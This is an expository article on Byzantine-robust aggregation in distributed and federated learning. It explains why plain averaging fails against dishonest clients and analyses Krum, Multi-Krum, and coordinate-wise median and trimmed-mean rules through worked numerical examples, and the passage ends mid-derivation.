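# Byzantine-robust aggregation rules for federated and distributed learning

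## Distributed training with dishonest clients, and why averaging fails

Distributed learning trains one machine-learning model on many computers at once. A central server keeps the model. Each of the other computers, called clients, uses some training data to compute a change that would make the model fit those data better, then sends that change to the server. The server combines the changes from all the clients into one. In federated learning, the clients are people's phones or other devices, and the training data stay on them.

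Servers usually combine the clients' proposals by averaging them, which allows a single client to control the result completely by sending a false proposal. Byzantine-robust aggregation rules replace the average with other functions, so that a minority of faulty or dishonest clients cannot take over the training. Most machine learning work on these rules dates from 2017 onwards, but it draws on ideas from robust statistics that are several decades older.

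### One round of training

A model has d adjustable numbers, its parameters, which together form a vector θ of length d. A loss function Q(θ) measures how badly the model predicts with those parameters. Its gradient ∇Q(θ), also a vector of length d, points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the parameters the opposite way. With n clients, one round of distributed gradient descent goes as follows:

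1. The server broadcasts the current parameters θₜ to all clients.
2. Each client i computes the gradient of the loss on a batch of training examples and sends the resulting vector gᵢ to the server.
3. The server applies an aggregation rule F, which turns the n vectors into one. In ordinary training F is the average.
4. The server takes a step of size γ, the learning rate: θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − γ·F(g₁, …, gₙ).

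In federated averaging, clients send models instead of gradients. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, started from the loop above, with the server weighting each client's gradient by s, the number of training examples the client holds. They pointed out that the server gets the same result if every client takes the gradient step itself and the server averages the resulting models. A client can then take many steps before it reports back. A client that makes E passes over its s examples in batches of B takes E·s/B steps; in one of their tests, 20 passes over 600 examples in batches of 50 came to 240 steps. They wanted to reduce communication because they expected phones to upload at 1 MB per second or less and to join only a few rounds a day. The extra local work cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

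The server then receives models, or equivalently model updates (the difference between a client's new model and the one the server broadcast). It must still combine n vectors of length d into one. McMahan and colleagues listed clients that send corrupted updates among the practical issues they did not address.

### What honest clients send

Even an honest client does not send the true gradient ∇Q(θ). It computes its gradient on a sample of examples, which adds a random error called gradient noise. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) states the two usual assumptions about this noise. Its mean is zero, so the client's estimate is unbiased, and its variance is bounded, meaning that its expected squared length never exceeds some fixed number σ². If the noise is also independent across clients, averaging n honest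 gradients divides the variance by n, which is the main reason for averaging.

Six honest clients training a model with two parameters might send

(0,2), (1,1), (1,2), (2,1), (2,3), (3,3).

The mean of these six vectors, called the honest mean, is (1.5, 2). Their average squared distance from it is about 1.58. Later sections use the same vectors to compare aggregation rules.

Many results also assume that the data is i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), meaning that every honest client draws its examples independently from the same distribution. McMahan and colleagues describe this as the result of distributing the training examples among the clients at random. But each phone holds what its owner typed or photographed, so honest gradients can differ for reasons other than noise. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) analyses this case.

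A neural network's loss can have many local minima, and finding the lowest may be computationally intractable, so theorists usually settle for a stationary point, a parameter setting at which the gradient is zero. Plain averaging provably reaches such a point if every client is honest, the noise has bounded variance, and the gradient does not change too abruptly as the parameters vary.

### The Byzantine model

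The name "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which presented agreement among unreliable computers as a story about generals, some of them traitors. Lamport, Shostak and Pease made the generals Byzantine to avoid offending any reader.

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) uses a model of Byzantine clients that is typical in machine learning. At most f of the n clients are Byzantine, and the server does not know which. A Byzantine client may send any vector. It knows the aggregation rule and what the honest clients are sending, and it can coordinate with the other Byzantine clients. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) also gives faulty machines complete knowledge of the system, and it applies the limit f to each round separately, so different machines may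 be faulty in different rounds.

The server is assumed to be honest and reliable, and Byzantine clients cannot tamper with other clients' messages. *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (2021) makes explicit that the channels guarantee integrity and authentication. They guarantee only that, not secrecy, so eavesdropping is one way an attacker could learn the honest gradients. A Byzantine client gains little by staying silent. Rounds are synchronous, so the server notices a missing vector, which Blanchard and colleagues count as zero. With the six honest gradients above and a silent seventh client, the average would shrink to about (1.29, 1.71), which is a shorter step in the right direction. In *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021) instead have the server expel the silent client, since only a faulty one would miss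 the deadline.

An honest server is the most convenient of these assumptions. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) notes that most earlier work had ignored the possibility of a Byzantine server. Blanchard and colleagues say that standard techniques can be used to replicate the server across several machines. Liu and colleagues note that clients can also simulate a server among themselves with a broadcast protocol, provided that f is below n/3.

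Few real attackers would know every honest gradient. The strong attacker model is still useful because a guarantee against it also covers weaker attackers and accidents, such as the stalled processes, computation errors and biased data samples that Blanchard and colleagues mention.

Papers in this field use conflicting notation. For example, *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) uses n for the number of examples on each machine, and *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li, 2018) uses σ for a property of the loss function, not noise. The table translates the letters for readers of the original papers. Here δ is the Byzantine fraction f/n.

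| Source | Clients (n) | Byzantine clients (f or δ) | Examples per client (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| McMahan and colleagues | K | none | nₖ |
| Blanchard and colleagues | n | f | fresh sample each round |
| *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* | m | q (number) | N/m |
| *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* | m | α (fraction) | n |
| Alistarh and colleagues | m | α (fraction) | one fresh example each round |

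Blanchard and colleagues also measure noise per coordinate, so their dσ² is the σ² of the other sections.

### One client controls any weighted sum

Suppose the server uses a fixed linear combination of the vectors V₁, …, Vₙ that it receives:

F = λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λₙVₙ,

where none of the weights λᵢ is zero. The plain average is the case in which every weight is 1/n, and the weighting by number of examples in federated averaging is another case. Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single Byzantine client can make F equal to any vector U it likes. Say that client n is the Byzantine one. It sends

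Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ.

The server multiplies this by λₙ and adds the other terms, which cancel and leave U, completing the proof. Setting λₙ to zero would prevent this attack, but, as Blanchard and colleagues observe, the server would first have to identify the Byzantine client.

For the plain average, the message is n·U minus the sum of the honest vectors. *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* (2019) gives the same formula.

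A seventh client now joins the six honest ones, so that n = 7, f = 1 and d = 2, and sends (20, −20). The seven vectors sum to (29, −8) and average about (4.14, −1.14). With a learning rate of 0.1, the honest mean would have moved the parameters by (−0.15, −0.20). The average of all seven moves them by (−0.41, +0.11), so the first parameter moves almost three times as far as it should and the second moves in the wrong direction.

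This attacker is in fact rather clumsy. The corrupted average still makes an angle of about 69 degrees with the honest mean, and a small enough step against it would still reduce the loss (taking the honest mean as the true gradient). An attacker who applies the lemma does much better with a vector of similar length. The honest vectors sum to (9,12). To turn the step around completely, the attacker chooses U = (−1.5, −2) and sends

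7·(−1.5, −2) − (9, 12) = (−19.5, −26).

The average is then exactly (−1.5, −2), so the server increases the loss as fast as it should have decreased it. To freeze training instead, the attacker chooses U = (0, 0) and sends (−9, −12).

The attack does not depend much on knowing the honest vectors exactly. If the attacker misjudges their sum by e, the average misses the intended target by only e/n. An attacker who holds similar data and receives the server's broadcast could estimate the honest gradients well enough to do serious damage.

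Averaging remains vulnerable in large networks if a fixed fraction of the clients are Byzantine. A lone attacker who wants to reverse the honest mean g must send −(2n−1)·g, which is conspicuously long when n is in the thousands. If f clients collude, each needs to send only −(2/δ − 1)·g, where δ = f/n. When a tenth of the clients are Byzantine, that is 19 times the length of the honest mean, whether there are twenty clients or a million.

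A server could try discarding suspiciously long vectors. It would then no longer be using a fixed linear combination, so the lemma would not apply. The robust rules in the following sections are also all non-linear.

### Why no rule survives when half the clients are Byzantine

The standard measure of this kind of failure in robust statistics is the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of n data points that an adversary must replace to push the estimate arbitrarily far away. It is 1/n for the mean, which is a weaker form of the lemma, and about 1/2 for the median. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, trace the breakdown point to Frank Hampel's 1968 dissertation and give this finite-sample form.

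No sensible rule can withstand corruption of more than about half its inputs. Davies and Gather illustrate this with a sample of six numbers: 1.5, 1.8, 1.3, and the same three with a large number L added to each. Suppose the honest data are 1.5, 1.8, 1.3, 1.5, 1.8, 1.3. An adversary who controls three of the six values can produce Davies and Gather's sample by adding L to the last three, or can instead subtract L from the first three. The first corrupted sample is the second with L added to all six values. If adding L to every input adds L to the rule's output, as it does for the mean and the median, then the outputs on the two corrupted samples are exactly L apart. As L grows, at least one of them must therefore move arbitrarily far from the output on the honest data.

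The same reasoning shows that, for n points, the breakdown point of such rules is at most ⌊(n+1)/2⌋/n. Rousseeuw, in a published comment on the paper, attributes this bound to work by Donoho in 1982 and notes that some rules attain it. With seven clients the bound is 4/7, so a rule that moves with the data can keep its output bounded against at most three Byzantine clients.

Suppose the six honest clients in the example are joined by six Byzantine clients, which copy the honest gradients and subtract 10 from every coordinate. The server receives two clusters of six vectors with the same shape, one around (1.5, 2) and one around (−8.5, −8), and it cannot tell from the vectors which cluster is honest. Averaging them gives (−3.5, −3), which points in the wrong direction if the first cluster is the honest one.

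More rounds of training would not solve the problem either. Liu and colleagues show this with two clients, one of them Byzantine, each with its own loss function. The algorithm must finish within a distance ε of the point that minimises the honest client's loss. The Byzantine client follows the algorithm correctly but uses a shifted copy of the honest client's loss, whose minimum lies slightly more than 2ε away. If ε is 1 and the two minima are at 0 and 2.1, the algorithm must finish between −1 and 1 if the first client is honest, and between 1.1 and 3.1 if the second is. These intervals do not overlap, and because the clients can behave this way indefinitely, no amount of history shows which one is honest. The proof covers deterministic algorithms, but an algorithm that chose between the clients with equal probability would be wrong half the time.

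In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) state the limit for aggregation rules without assuming that the output shifts with the data. They require the squared distance between the output and the honest mean to be at most a fixed multiple of the honest vectors' average squared spread, and they show that this is possible only if n is greater than 2f. When all honest vectors are identical, their spread is zero, so the rule must return their common value exactly. If the vectors form two equal groups, each with its own common value, either group could be the honest one, so the rule would have to return both values.

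A rule can trivially exceed the limit of one half by ignoring its inputs and always returning the same vector, which gives it a breakdown point of 1. Davies and Gather give a less trivial example. When the range of possible answers is known beforehand, a rule can restrict its estimate to that range, and no amount of corruption can then carry the estimate to infinity. The estimate can still be wrong within that range, but the breakdown point does not measure this error.

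### Three aims that papers mix together

The literature uses "robust" and "resilient" for at least three different properties, and a result about one often does not hold for the others.

The weakest robustness guarantee is that the output is bounded, so Byzantine clients cannot push the aggregate arbitrarily far. A server can satisfy this without learning anything. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* gives the example of a server that always outputs zero, which no attacker can affect.

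Convergence is a stronger requirement, that the whole training run ends at good parameters. Farhadkhani and colleagues require the expected squared length of the gradient at the final parameters to be at most ε, and call this (f, ε)-resilience. Liu and colleagues use the same name for a different condition, that the final parameters lie within distance ε of a minimum of the honest clients' combined loss. Alistarh and colleagues bound the gap between the final loss and the lowest possible loss. These three measures can give very different results. For the loss Q(θ) = θ²/2 and a final parameter of 0.1, the distance to the minimum is 0.1, the loss gap is 0.005 and the squared gradient is 0.01. Multiplying the loss by 100 leaves the minimum and the distance unchanged, but raises the gap to 0.5 and the squared gradient to 100. Liu and colleagues prefer distance for this reason. Distance is seldom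 usable for neural networks, though, because theorists can rarely say where the minimum is.

Convergence theorems also tend not to guarantee that training reaches a stationary point. Blanchard and colleagues interpret their result as showing that the parameters reach a region where the loss is "almost flat", meaning the gradient's norm is at most a certain multiple of the noise. Inside that region, Byzantine clients can use the noise to disguise their updates and bias the server's choice. A rule with a bounded output may not reach even that region. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) points to attacks from 2019 and 2020 that defeat standard robust rules, and concludes that changing the aggregation rule is not enough for provable robustness.

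The most demanding aim, and presumably the one that matters to anyone deploying such a system, is a model as good as training without attackers would have produced. Alistarh and colleagues want the overhead of protection to vanish as the Byzantine fraction δ goes to zero. For convex losses (those with a single valley), ordinary training needs on the order of 1/(ε²n) rounds to bring the loss within ε of its minimum, leaving out constants and a term that is usually smaller. Their algorithm needs on the order of 1/(ε²n) + δ²/ε², up to logarithmic factors. With f Byzantine clients among n, the second term is f²/n times the first. Ten Byzantine clients among a hundred therefore roughly double the number of rounds, and thirty multiply it by about ten.

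A model with low loss on the training data may still predict poorly on new data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) finds that Byzantine clients hurt performance on new data more than data poisoning does. In data poisoning, the attacker can corrupt training examples, but the client still computes its gradient correctly.

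## Krum and Multi-Krum: choosing the gradients closest to their neighbours

Krum is an aggregation rule that returns whichever of the clients' vectors lies closest to its nearest neighbours. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) presented it as the first provably Byzantine-resilient algorithm for distributed stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on randomly sampled examples. Krum is named after a Bulgarian khan of the early ninth century who attacked the Byzantine Empire.

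### Two simpler ideas

Instead of averaging, a server could pick the vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others. In *Brief Announcement*, a short version of the same work, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues explain why this rule tolerates one Byzantine client but not two. The point with the smallest sum of squared distances to a set of vectors is their average. One of two colluding clients can therefore send a vector that moves the average to wherever the pair wants it, while the other sends exactly that point, which the server picks over every honest vector. A single attacker cannot do both, because a vector far enough out to move the average this way ends up farther from it than the honest vectors do.

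Suppose two colluders join the six honest clients of the running example, whose mean is (1.5, 2), and want to reverse the step. The first sends (−19.5, −26), the same message that a lone attacker used against the plain average. This moves the average of the seven vectors to (−1.5, −2). The second colluder sends a vector equal to that average, which leaves the average unchanged. Its squared distances to the other vectors sum to 1,059.5, compared with 1,181.5 for the best honest candidate, (1, 1), so the server selects it and steps in exactly the wrong direction. The attack works even though the server does not select the first colluder's much longer vector.

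The second idea is to examine every subset of n − f vectors and keep the one with the smallest diameter, where the diameter is the largest distance between any two members. In the version in Payberah's *Roubust Learning* (2020), the server then averages that subset. This works well on the original example with one attacker at (20, −20). The six honest vectors have a diameter of about 3.2, every other subset of six has a diameter of at least 29, and the server recovers the honest mean. But there are 4,845 ways to leave out four clients of twenty, and about 3 × 10²⁵ ways to leave out thirty of a hundred. Blanchard and colleagues call this exponential growth in computation prohibitive.

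### How Krum chooses

Krum keeps the distance score of the first idea but ignores distant vectors, as the second idea does:

1. For each vector Vᵢ, the server computes the squared distance to every other vector.
2. It adds up the n − f − 2 smallest of these. The sum is the score of Vᵢ.
3. It returns the vector with the lowest score. If several tie, it takes the one from the client with the lowest number.

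With n = 7 and f = 1, each score adds four squared distances.

| Vector | Squared distances to its four nearest neighbours | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | 1, 2, 5, 5 | 13 |
| (1, 1) | 1, 1, 2, 5 | 9 |
| (1, 2) | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 6 |
| (2, 1) | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 12 |
| (2, 3) | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 12 |
| (3, 3) | 1, 5, 5, 8 | 19 |
| (20, −20) | 765, 802, 818, 845 | 3,230 |

Krum returns (1, 2), which is 0.5 from the honest mean and differs from it in direction by about 10 degrees. The two colluders do no better than the lone attacker. With n = 8 and f = 2, each score is still the sum of four distances, the honest scores stay the same, and the planted vector (−1.5, −2) scores 77.

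An attacker can still influence the choice by sending a vector close to the honest ones. If the seventh client sends a copy of (1, 1), the original and the copy each score 4 while (1, 2) scores 5, so Krum returns (1, 1) and the server takes a shorter step. If the client instead copies the outlying vector (3, 3), the original and the copy each score 11, and Krum still returns (1, 2), which scores 6.

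Any rule needs n > 2f, but Krum's guarantee requires n > 2f + 2. With twenty clients, this lowers the maximum number of Byzantine clients from nine to eight. The stricter condition is needed because Krum can fail when n = 7 and f = 3, where each score adds only two distances. If the three Byzantine clients all send the same vector, each has two neighbours at distance zero and so scores zero, and Krum selects their vector, whatever it is. Bareilles and colleagues count one more neighbour in the score and prove an error bound for that version whenever n > 2f.

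The server computes n(n−1)/2 distances, and each takes a pass over d coordinates, so the running time is O(n²d). With 20 clients, the server computes 190 distances, which is roughly ten times the work of averaging, and with 1,000 clients it does about 500 times the work. The running time grows only linearly with d. Blanchard and colleagues contrast this with approximate agreement, an older method for agreeing on vectors, whose O(nᵈ) running time rules it out for neural networks.

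### What "(α, f)-Byzantine resilient" means

To prove anything about training with Krum, Blanchard and colleagues first had to say what a good output is. Let the honest vectors be independent draws of a random vector G whose mean is the true gradient g. An aggregation rule F is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient, for an angle α of at least 0 and less than 90 degrees, if it meets two conditions whatever the f Byzantine clients send:

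(i) ⟨E F, g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α)·‖g‖² > 0.

(ii) For r = 2, 3 and 4, E‖F‖ʳ is at most a linear combination of products E‖G‖^r₁ · … · E‖G‖^rₙ₋₁ whose exponents add up to r.

Here E is the expected value over the clients' random samples, and ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product, which is positive when two vectors point less than 90 degrees apart.

Condition (i) makes the expected step go downhill. It holds if E F lies in a ball around g with radius ‖g‖·sin α. For example, if g = (1.5, 2) and α = 30 degrees, then ‖g‖ = 2.5, the radius is 1.25, and every vector in the ball points within 30 degrees of g.

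Condition (i) is weaker than requiring the expected output to lie in the ball. The average that the attacker at (20, −20) produced, (4.14, −1.14), has an inner product of 3.93 with g = (1.5, 2). At 30 degrees, condition (i) requires only 3.125, so an expected output like this would pass while pointing 69 degrees away from g. *Supplementary proofs*, the mathematical appendix to a robust training system called AggregaThor, treats condition (i) as confining the output to a cone of angle α, but that follows from the ball and not from condition (i) alone.

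Condition (ii) bounds the second, third and fourth moments of the output's size using those of honest gradients. Without this bound, a rule whose output is right on average but occasionally enormous could move the parameters very far in a single round. The bound also lets the convergence proof reuse an existing analysis of ordinary SGD.

### The guarantee and its constant

Proposition 1 of the 2017 paper states that Krum is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient if n > 2f + 2, the honest gradients are i.i.d. and unbiased, and their noise is small compared with the gradient:

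η(n, f)·σ < ‖g‖, with sin α = η(n, f)·σ / ‖g‖.

Here σ² is the noise variance over all coordinates together. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, restate the result with the constant

η(n, f)² = 2·( n − f + [ f(n−f−2) + f²(n−f−1) ] / (n−2f−2) ).

For n = 20 and f = 4, the bracket is 56 + 240 = 296. Dividing by 10, adding 16 and doubling gives 91.2, whose square root, η, is about 9.55. The noise σ must therefore stay below about a tenth of the gradient's length. If σ is a twentieth of that length, sin α is 0.48 and the expected output points within 29 degrees of the true gradient.

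| n | f | η(n, f) | Largest noise σ allowed, as a share of ‖g‖ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 4.24 | 24% |
| 20 | 0 | 6.32 | 16% |
| 20 | 4 | 9.55 | 10% |
| 20 | 8 | 28.4 | 3.5% |
| 100 | 20 | 36.1 | 2.8% |

This requirement is strict. In the running example, the honest vectors have a spread of about 1.26, or 50% of the length of their mean (2.5), so the proposition does not cover it, even though Krum's output there was good. The requirement also becomes stricter as clients are added. With a fifth of the clients Byzantine, going from twenty clients to a hundred nearly quadruples η.

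### Why a winning Byzantine vector must lie near honest ones

The proof is hardest when Krum selects a Byzantine vector, because that vector may depend on everything the honest clients sent. The argument in *Supplementary proofs* uses only the scores and some counting.

Let B be the selected Byzantine vector. B has the lowest score, so its score is no higher than that of any honest vector V. At most f of B's n − f − 2 neighbours are Byzantine, so at least n − 2f − 2 are honest, which is a positive number because n > 2f + 2. The squared distances from B to its honest neighbours are part of B's score, so they add up to no more than the score of V.

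The attackers cannot make the score of V arbitrarily large. Of the n − 1 other vectors, n − f − 2 are neighbours of V and f + 1 are not. At most f vectors are Byzantine, so at least one non-neighbour is honest, and no Byzantine neighbour of V is farther from V than this honest vector. Distances between honest vectors therefore bound the score of V, which in turn bounds how far B can be from its honest neighbours.

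In the example, the vector (1, 2) scores at most 6, whatever the seventh client sends. Krum therefore selects an attacker's vector only if its squared distances from four honest neighbours add up to at most 6, which puts it within about 1.2 of their mean.

Two independent honest vectors have an expected squared distance of 2σ², because each contributes σ² of noise. If Krum selects an honest vector, its expected squared distance from the average of its honest neighbours is at most 2σ². If Krum selects a Byzantine vector, the bound is 2σ² times a factor that depends on n and f. The proof then adds up these bounds over all n clients, although Krum selects only one. This loose step is why η equals √(2n) even when no client is Byzantine.

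One step of the proof incorrectly assumes that the average of the selected vector's honest neighbours has expectation g. This average can be biased, because which honest vectors are neighbours depends on their values and on the attack. Allowing for the bias adds at most √((n−f)/(n−2f−2)) to η. For n = 20 and f = 4, this raises η from 9.55 to about 10.8, so the conclusion still holds with a slightly worse constant.

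### Where the premises fail

Blanchard and colleagues go on to prove that training converges. Their theorem assumes a smooth, non-negative loss, learning rates that shrink neither too fast nor too slowly (1/t in round t would do), honest gradients with bounded moments, and a loss that pulls the parameters back when they stray very far. It also assumes that the noise condition holds at every parameter setting θ:

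η(n, f)·σ(θ) ≤ ‖∇Q(θ)‖·sin α.

Under these assumptions the gradient converges to zero with probability 1.

The last assumption is hard to reconcile with the conclusion. At a stationary point the right-hand side is zero, so the noise must also be zero, and every batch of examples must give a gradient of exactly zero. A model that fits all its training examples perfectly can satisfy this. Otherwise the condition fails as training approaches a stationary point. The guarantee is instead that training reaches an "almost flat" region, where the gradient's length is at most η·σ. For the loss Q(θ) = θ²/2 with σ = 1, n = 20 and f = 4, that region is everything between −9.55 and 9.55, so the guarantee covers a run that starts at θ = 100 only until it enters this region.

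Some of this weakness is specific to Krum. Xie and colleagues proved the same kind of resilience for the coordinate-wise median with a constant of √(n−f), which is 4 for n = 20 and f = 4. This smaller constant shrinks the region without a guarantee but does not remove it. Larger batches also shrink the region by reducing σ, but the condition can require very large batches.

Another objection to Krum is that it discards nearly all the honest gradients. When twenty clients compute gradients, the server uses only one, so it loses the noise reduction that averaging provides, even when there is no attacker. The two-dimensional example understates this loss, because (1, 2) happens to lie much closer to the honest mean than a typical honest vector does. When the noise is spread over thousands of independent coordinates, all the honest vectors are about equally far from their mean, so the most central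 one is hardly better than one picked at random.

### Multi-Krum

Multi-Krum computes the same scores but returns the average of the m lowest-scoring vectors. Setting m = 1 gives Krum and m = n gives plain averaging. In the example, the six honest clients have the lowest scores, so Multi-Krum with m = 6 returns their mean, (1.5, 2). Payberah restricts m to at most n − f − 2, which is 4 here. With m = 4, Multi-Krum averages the four lowest-scoring vectors, (1, 2), (1, 1), (2, 1) and (2, 3), and returns (1.5, 1.75).

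The exact recovery depends on the attacker's vector being far from the honest ones. If the seventh client sends (0, 0) instead of (20, −20), it scores 16, while the honest vector (3, 3) scores 19. Multi-Krum with m = 6 then excludes (3, 3), includes (0, 0) and returns (1, 1.5). This step is still reasonable but about 28% shorter than the honest one.

*Supplementary proofs* gives Multi-Krum's speed relative to averaging as about √(m/n) when every client is honest, because the error in an average of m gradients is proportional to 1/√m. With n = 20 and f = 4, this ratio is 0.84 for m = 14 and 0.22 for m = 1. If speed is measured by the number of rounds needed to reach the same error, the ratio is m/n, which is 0.70 for m = 14 and 0.05 for m = 1. *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2019) uses this second form for multi-Bulyan, a later rule.

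Multi-Krum's robustness took longer to prove than Krum's. *Supplementary proofs* argues that each of the m selected vectors lies in the cone around the true gradient, and that averaging vectors in a cone gives another vector in it. The proof is incomplete as written, because it takes an inequality that holds only for the best-scoring vector and applies it to the worst-scoring of the m. The constant in the lemma is also smaller than the one derived in its proof (8.6 against 9.55 for n = 20, f = 4 and m = 14). Bareilles and colleagues describe their 2026 proof as the first for Multi-Krum; it bounds the error relative to the spread of the honest vectors.

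Multi-Krum therefore addresses Krum's wasted work, but not its problem near stationary points. Its guarantee in *Supplementary proofs* depends on the same noise condition as Krum's, so it also fails near those points.

Both rules also need f, the number of malicious clients, as an input. In Flower, a software framework for federated learning, the operator supplies this number (*Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum*), but an operator who is worried about attackers will rarely know it.

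### The first experiments

*Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017) tested Krum by training small neural networks on MNIST, which has 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and spambase, a spam-filtering dataset with 4,601 entries. Honest clients used batches of only three examples, and about a third of the clients were Byzantine in the attacked runs. According to the three referees' reports on the paper's NIPS page, Krum did much better than averaging when a third of the clients attacked, but far worse when none did. One referee voted against the paper mainly because of the poor results without attackers, arguing that few practitioners would accept the loss of accuracy to guard against such a high rate of failure.

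The tiny batches probably exaggerate that penalty. Each Krum step used three examples, whereas averaging twenty clients would have used sixty. The small batches also make the noise large, so the runs provide little evidence about what happens when the proposition's condition holds. The experiments also included larger batches, with the error measured after 500 rounds. Another NIPS referee pointed out that 500 rounds with 100 examples each come to 50,000 examples, less than one pass through MNIST, so the comparison describes an early stage of training. The same referee objected that testing Multi-Krum only with m = n − f presupposes that the server knows the number of attackers and does not show how the choice of m trades speed against safety. Even so, Bareilles and colleagues cite several later comparisons that also found an advantage for Multi-Krum over Krum, and note that some recent studies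 no longer test Krum.

Xie and colleagues ran an independent test with 20 clients, 6 of them Byzantine in the attacked runs. They trained a network with two hidden layers on MNIST for 500 rounds with batches of 32, and averaged the results of ten repetitions. Without attackers, Multi-Krum matched averaging and Krum was among the slowest rules, though all the gaps were small. The batches were ten times larger than in the original experiments, so the small gaps fit the suspicion that tiny batches caused much of Krum's early disadvantage. In the first attack, the Byzantine clients sent random vectors with a standard deviation of 200 per coordinate, which slowed Multi-Krum slightly and Krum somewhat more. In the second, they sent the negative sum of all honest gradients multiplied by 10²⁰. Krum converged more slowly than without attackers but reached the same accuracy, and Multi-Krum came close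 to the best rule tested.

The same test included the medoid, which picks the vector with the smallest sum of unsquared distances to all the others. It withstood the random vectors but failed against the second attack. This failure is odd, because each of the six identical Byzantine vectors is far from fourteen others, while each honest vector is far from only six, so an honest vector should have the smallest sum. A numerical overflow may explain the failure, since the square of a number as large as 10²⁰ exceeds what standard 32-bit arithmetic can represent. If so, the result is poor evidence against the medoid. The two colluders described earlier would not defeat the medoid in the running example, because their attack exploits squared distances. The unsquared distances from the planted vector (−1.5, −2) sum to about 60, compared with about 46 for the honest vector (1, 1).

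Both attacks used very long vectors, which Krum's score is best at excluding. It is much worse at detecting a large error confined to a single coordinate. Xie and colleagues also tried corrupting individual numbers instead of whole clients. In each of the first 1,000 coordinates, they flipped bits in one of the 20 values that the server received. Krum and Multi-Krum both got stuck at bad solutions, whatever value of f the server assumed. This attack breaks the rules' assumptions, since every client may send a damaged vector and so count as Byzantine. But it also shows a limitation of choosing whole vectors. If every vector contains a bad number, no choice is safe, even though 19 of the 20 values in each coordinate are correct.

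## Coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean

Unlike Krum, which picks a whole vector, the coordinate-wise median and the coordinate-wise trimmed mean treat each of the d coordinates as a separate problem. For each coordinate, the server sorts the n numbers it received and reduces them to one:

- The median is the middle number, or the average of the two middle numbers if n is even.
- The trimmed mean discards the b smallest and the b largest numbers and averages the other n − 2b.

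With b = 0 the trimmed mean is the plain average, and with the largest possible b it is the median. For the running example, including the attacker's vector (20, −20), the two rules give:

| Coordinate | Sorted numbers | Median | Trimmed mean, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 20 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Second | −20, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 1.8 |

The median is therefore (2, 2), a vector that no client sent. It is 0.5 from the honest mean (1.5, 2), the same distance as Krum's choice. The trimmed mean, (1.8, 1.8), is 0.36 away. Trimming removes both of the attacker's numbers, but it also removes the 0 in the first coordinate and a 3 in the second, which came from different honest clients.

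Computing either rule by sorting every coordinate takes O(dn log n) time. Xie and colleagues note that a selection algorithm, which finds the middle number without sorting the rest, computes the median in O(nd) time on average. Plain averaging also takes O(nd) time, whereas Krum takes O(n²d).

### How far a minority can move the output

A median depends on the order of the numbers, not on the distances between them. *The Exact Approximation Ratio of Uniformly Rotated Coordinate-wise Median* (2026) gives the sample 0, 0, 1, 1, 7, whose median stays at 1 however much the 7 increases.

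Suppose n is odd and fewer than half the clients are Byzantine. The median and the numbers above it in the sorted list make up (n+1)/2 numbers. That is more than f, so at least one of them is honest, and the median cannot exceed the largest honest number. The same argument from below shows that the median cannot be less than the smallest honest number. The trimmed mean also stays within this range if b is at least f. *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) points out that a Byzantine number larger than every honest one would be among the f largest, so the server would discard it.

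The honest range can be wide, but a minority usually cannot move the median across all of it. *Phocas* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018) proves a lemma that implies a tighter limit: the kth smallest number received lies between the (k − f)th and the kth smallest honest numbers. In the example, the median is the fourth smallest of seven numbers and f = 1, so it lies between the third and fourth smallest honest numbers, which are 1 and 2 in the first coordinate and both 2 in the second. The median therefore stays between (1, 2) and (2, 2) whatever the seventh client sends. The trimmed mean can never be more than 0.36 from the honest mean, so the attacker at (20, −20) already does the most damage possible to both rules.

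These limits apply to each coordinate separately, and the output can still be a poor vector. Suppose three clients, all honest, send

(1, 1, −5), (1, −5, 1), (−5, 1, 1).

The mean is −1 and the median is 1 in every coordinate. The server should get (−1, −1, −1) but gets (1, 1, 1), which points in the opposite direction, even though there is no attacker. This output is outside the honest vectors' convex hull, the set of all their weighted averages with non-negative weights, because the coordinates of every vector in the hull add up to −3 and those of (1, 1, 1) add up to 3. *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (2026) uses a similar arrangement to show that a convex set can contain three points but not their coordinate-wise median.

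### The error bounds

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* analyses gradient descent with both rules. Each client holds s examples, all drawn independently from the same distribution, and computes its gradient on all of them in every round. Here Q(θ) is the expected loss on a new example, so the results cover performance on new data.

The main step is to find a bound Δ on the distance between the aggregated gradient and the true one that holds at every θ. Suppose the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at a rate of at least λ in every direction, and that its gradient changes at a rate of at most L. With a learning rate of 1/L, the distance to the minimum θ* after T rounds satisfies

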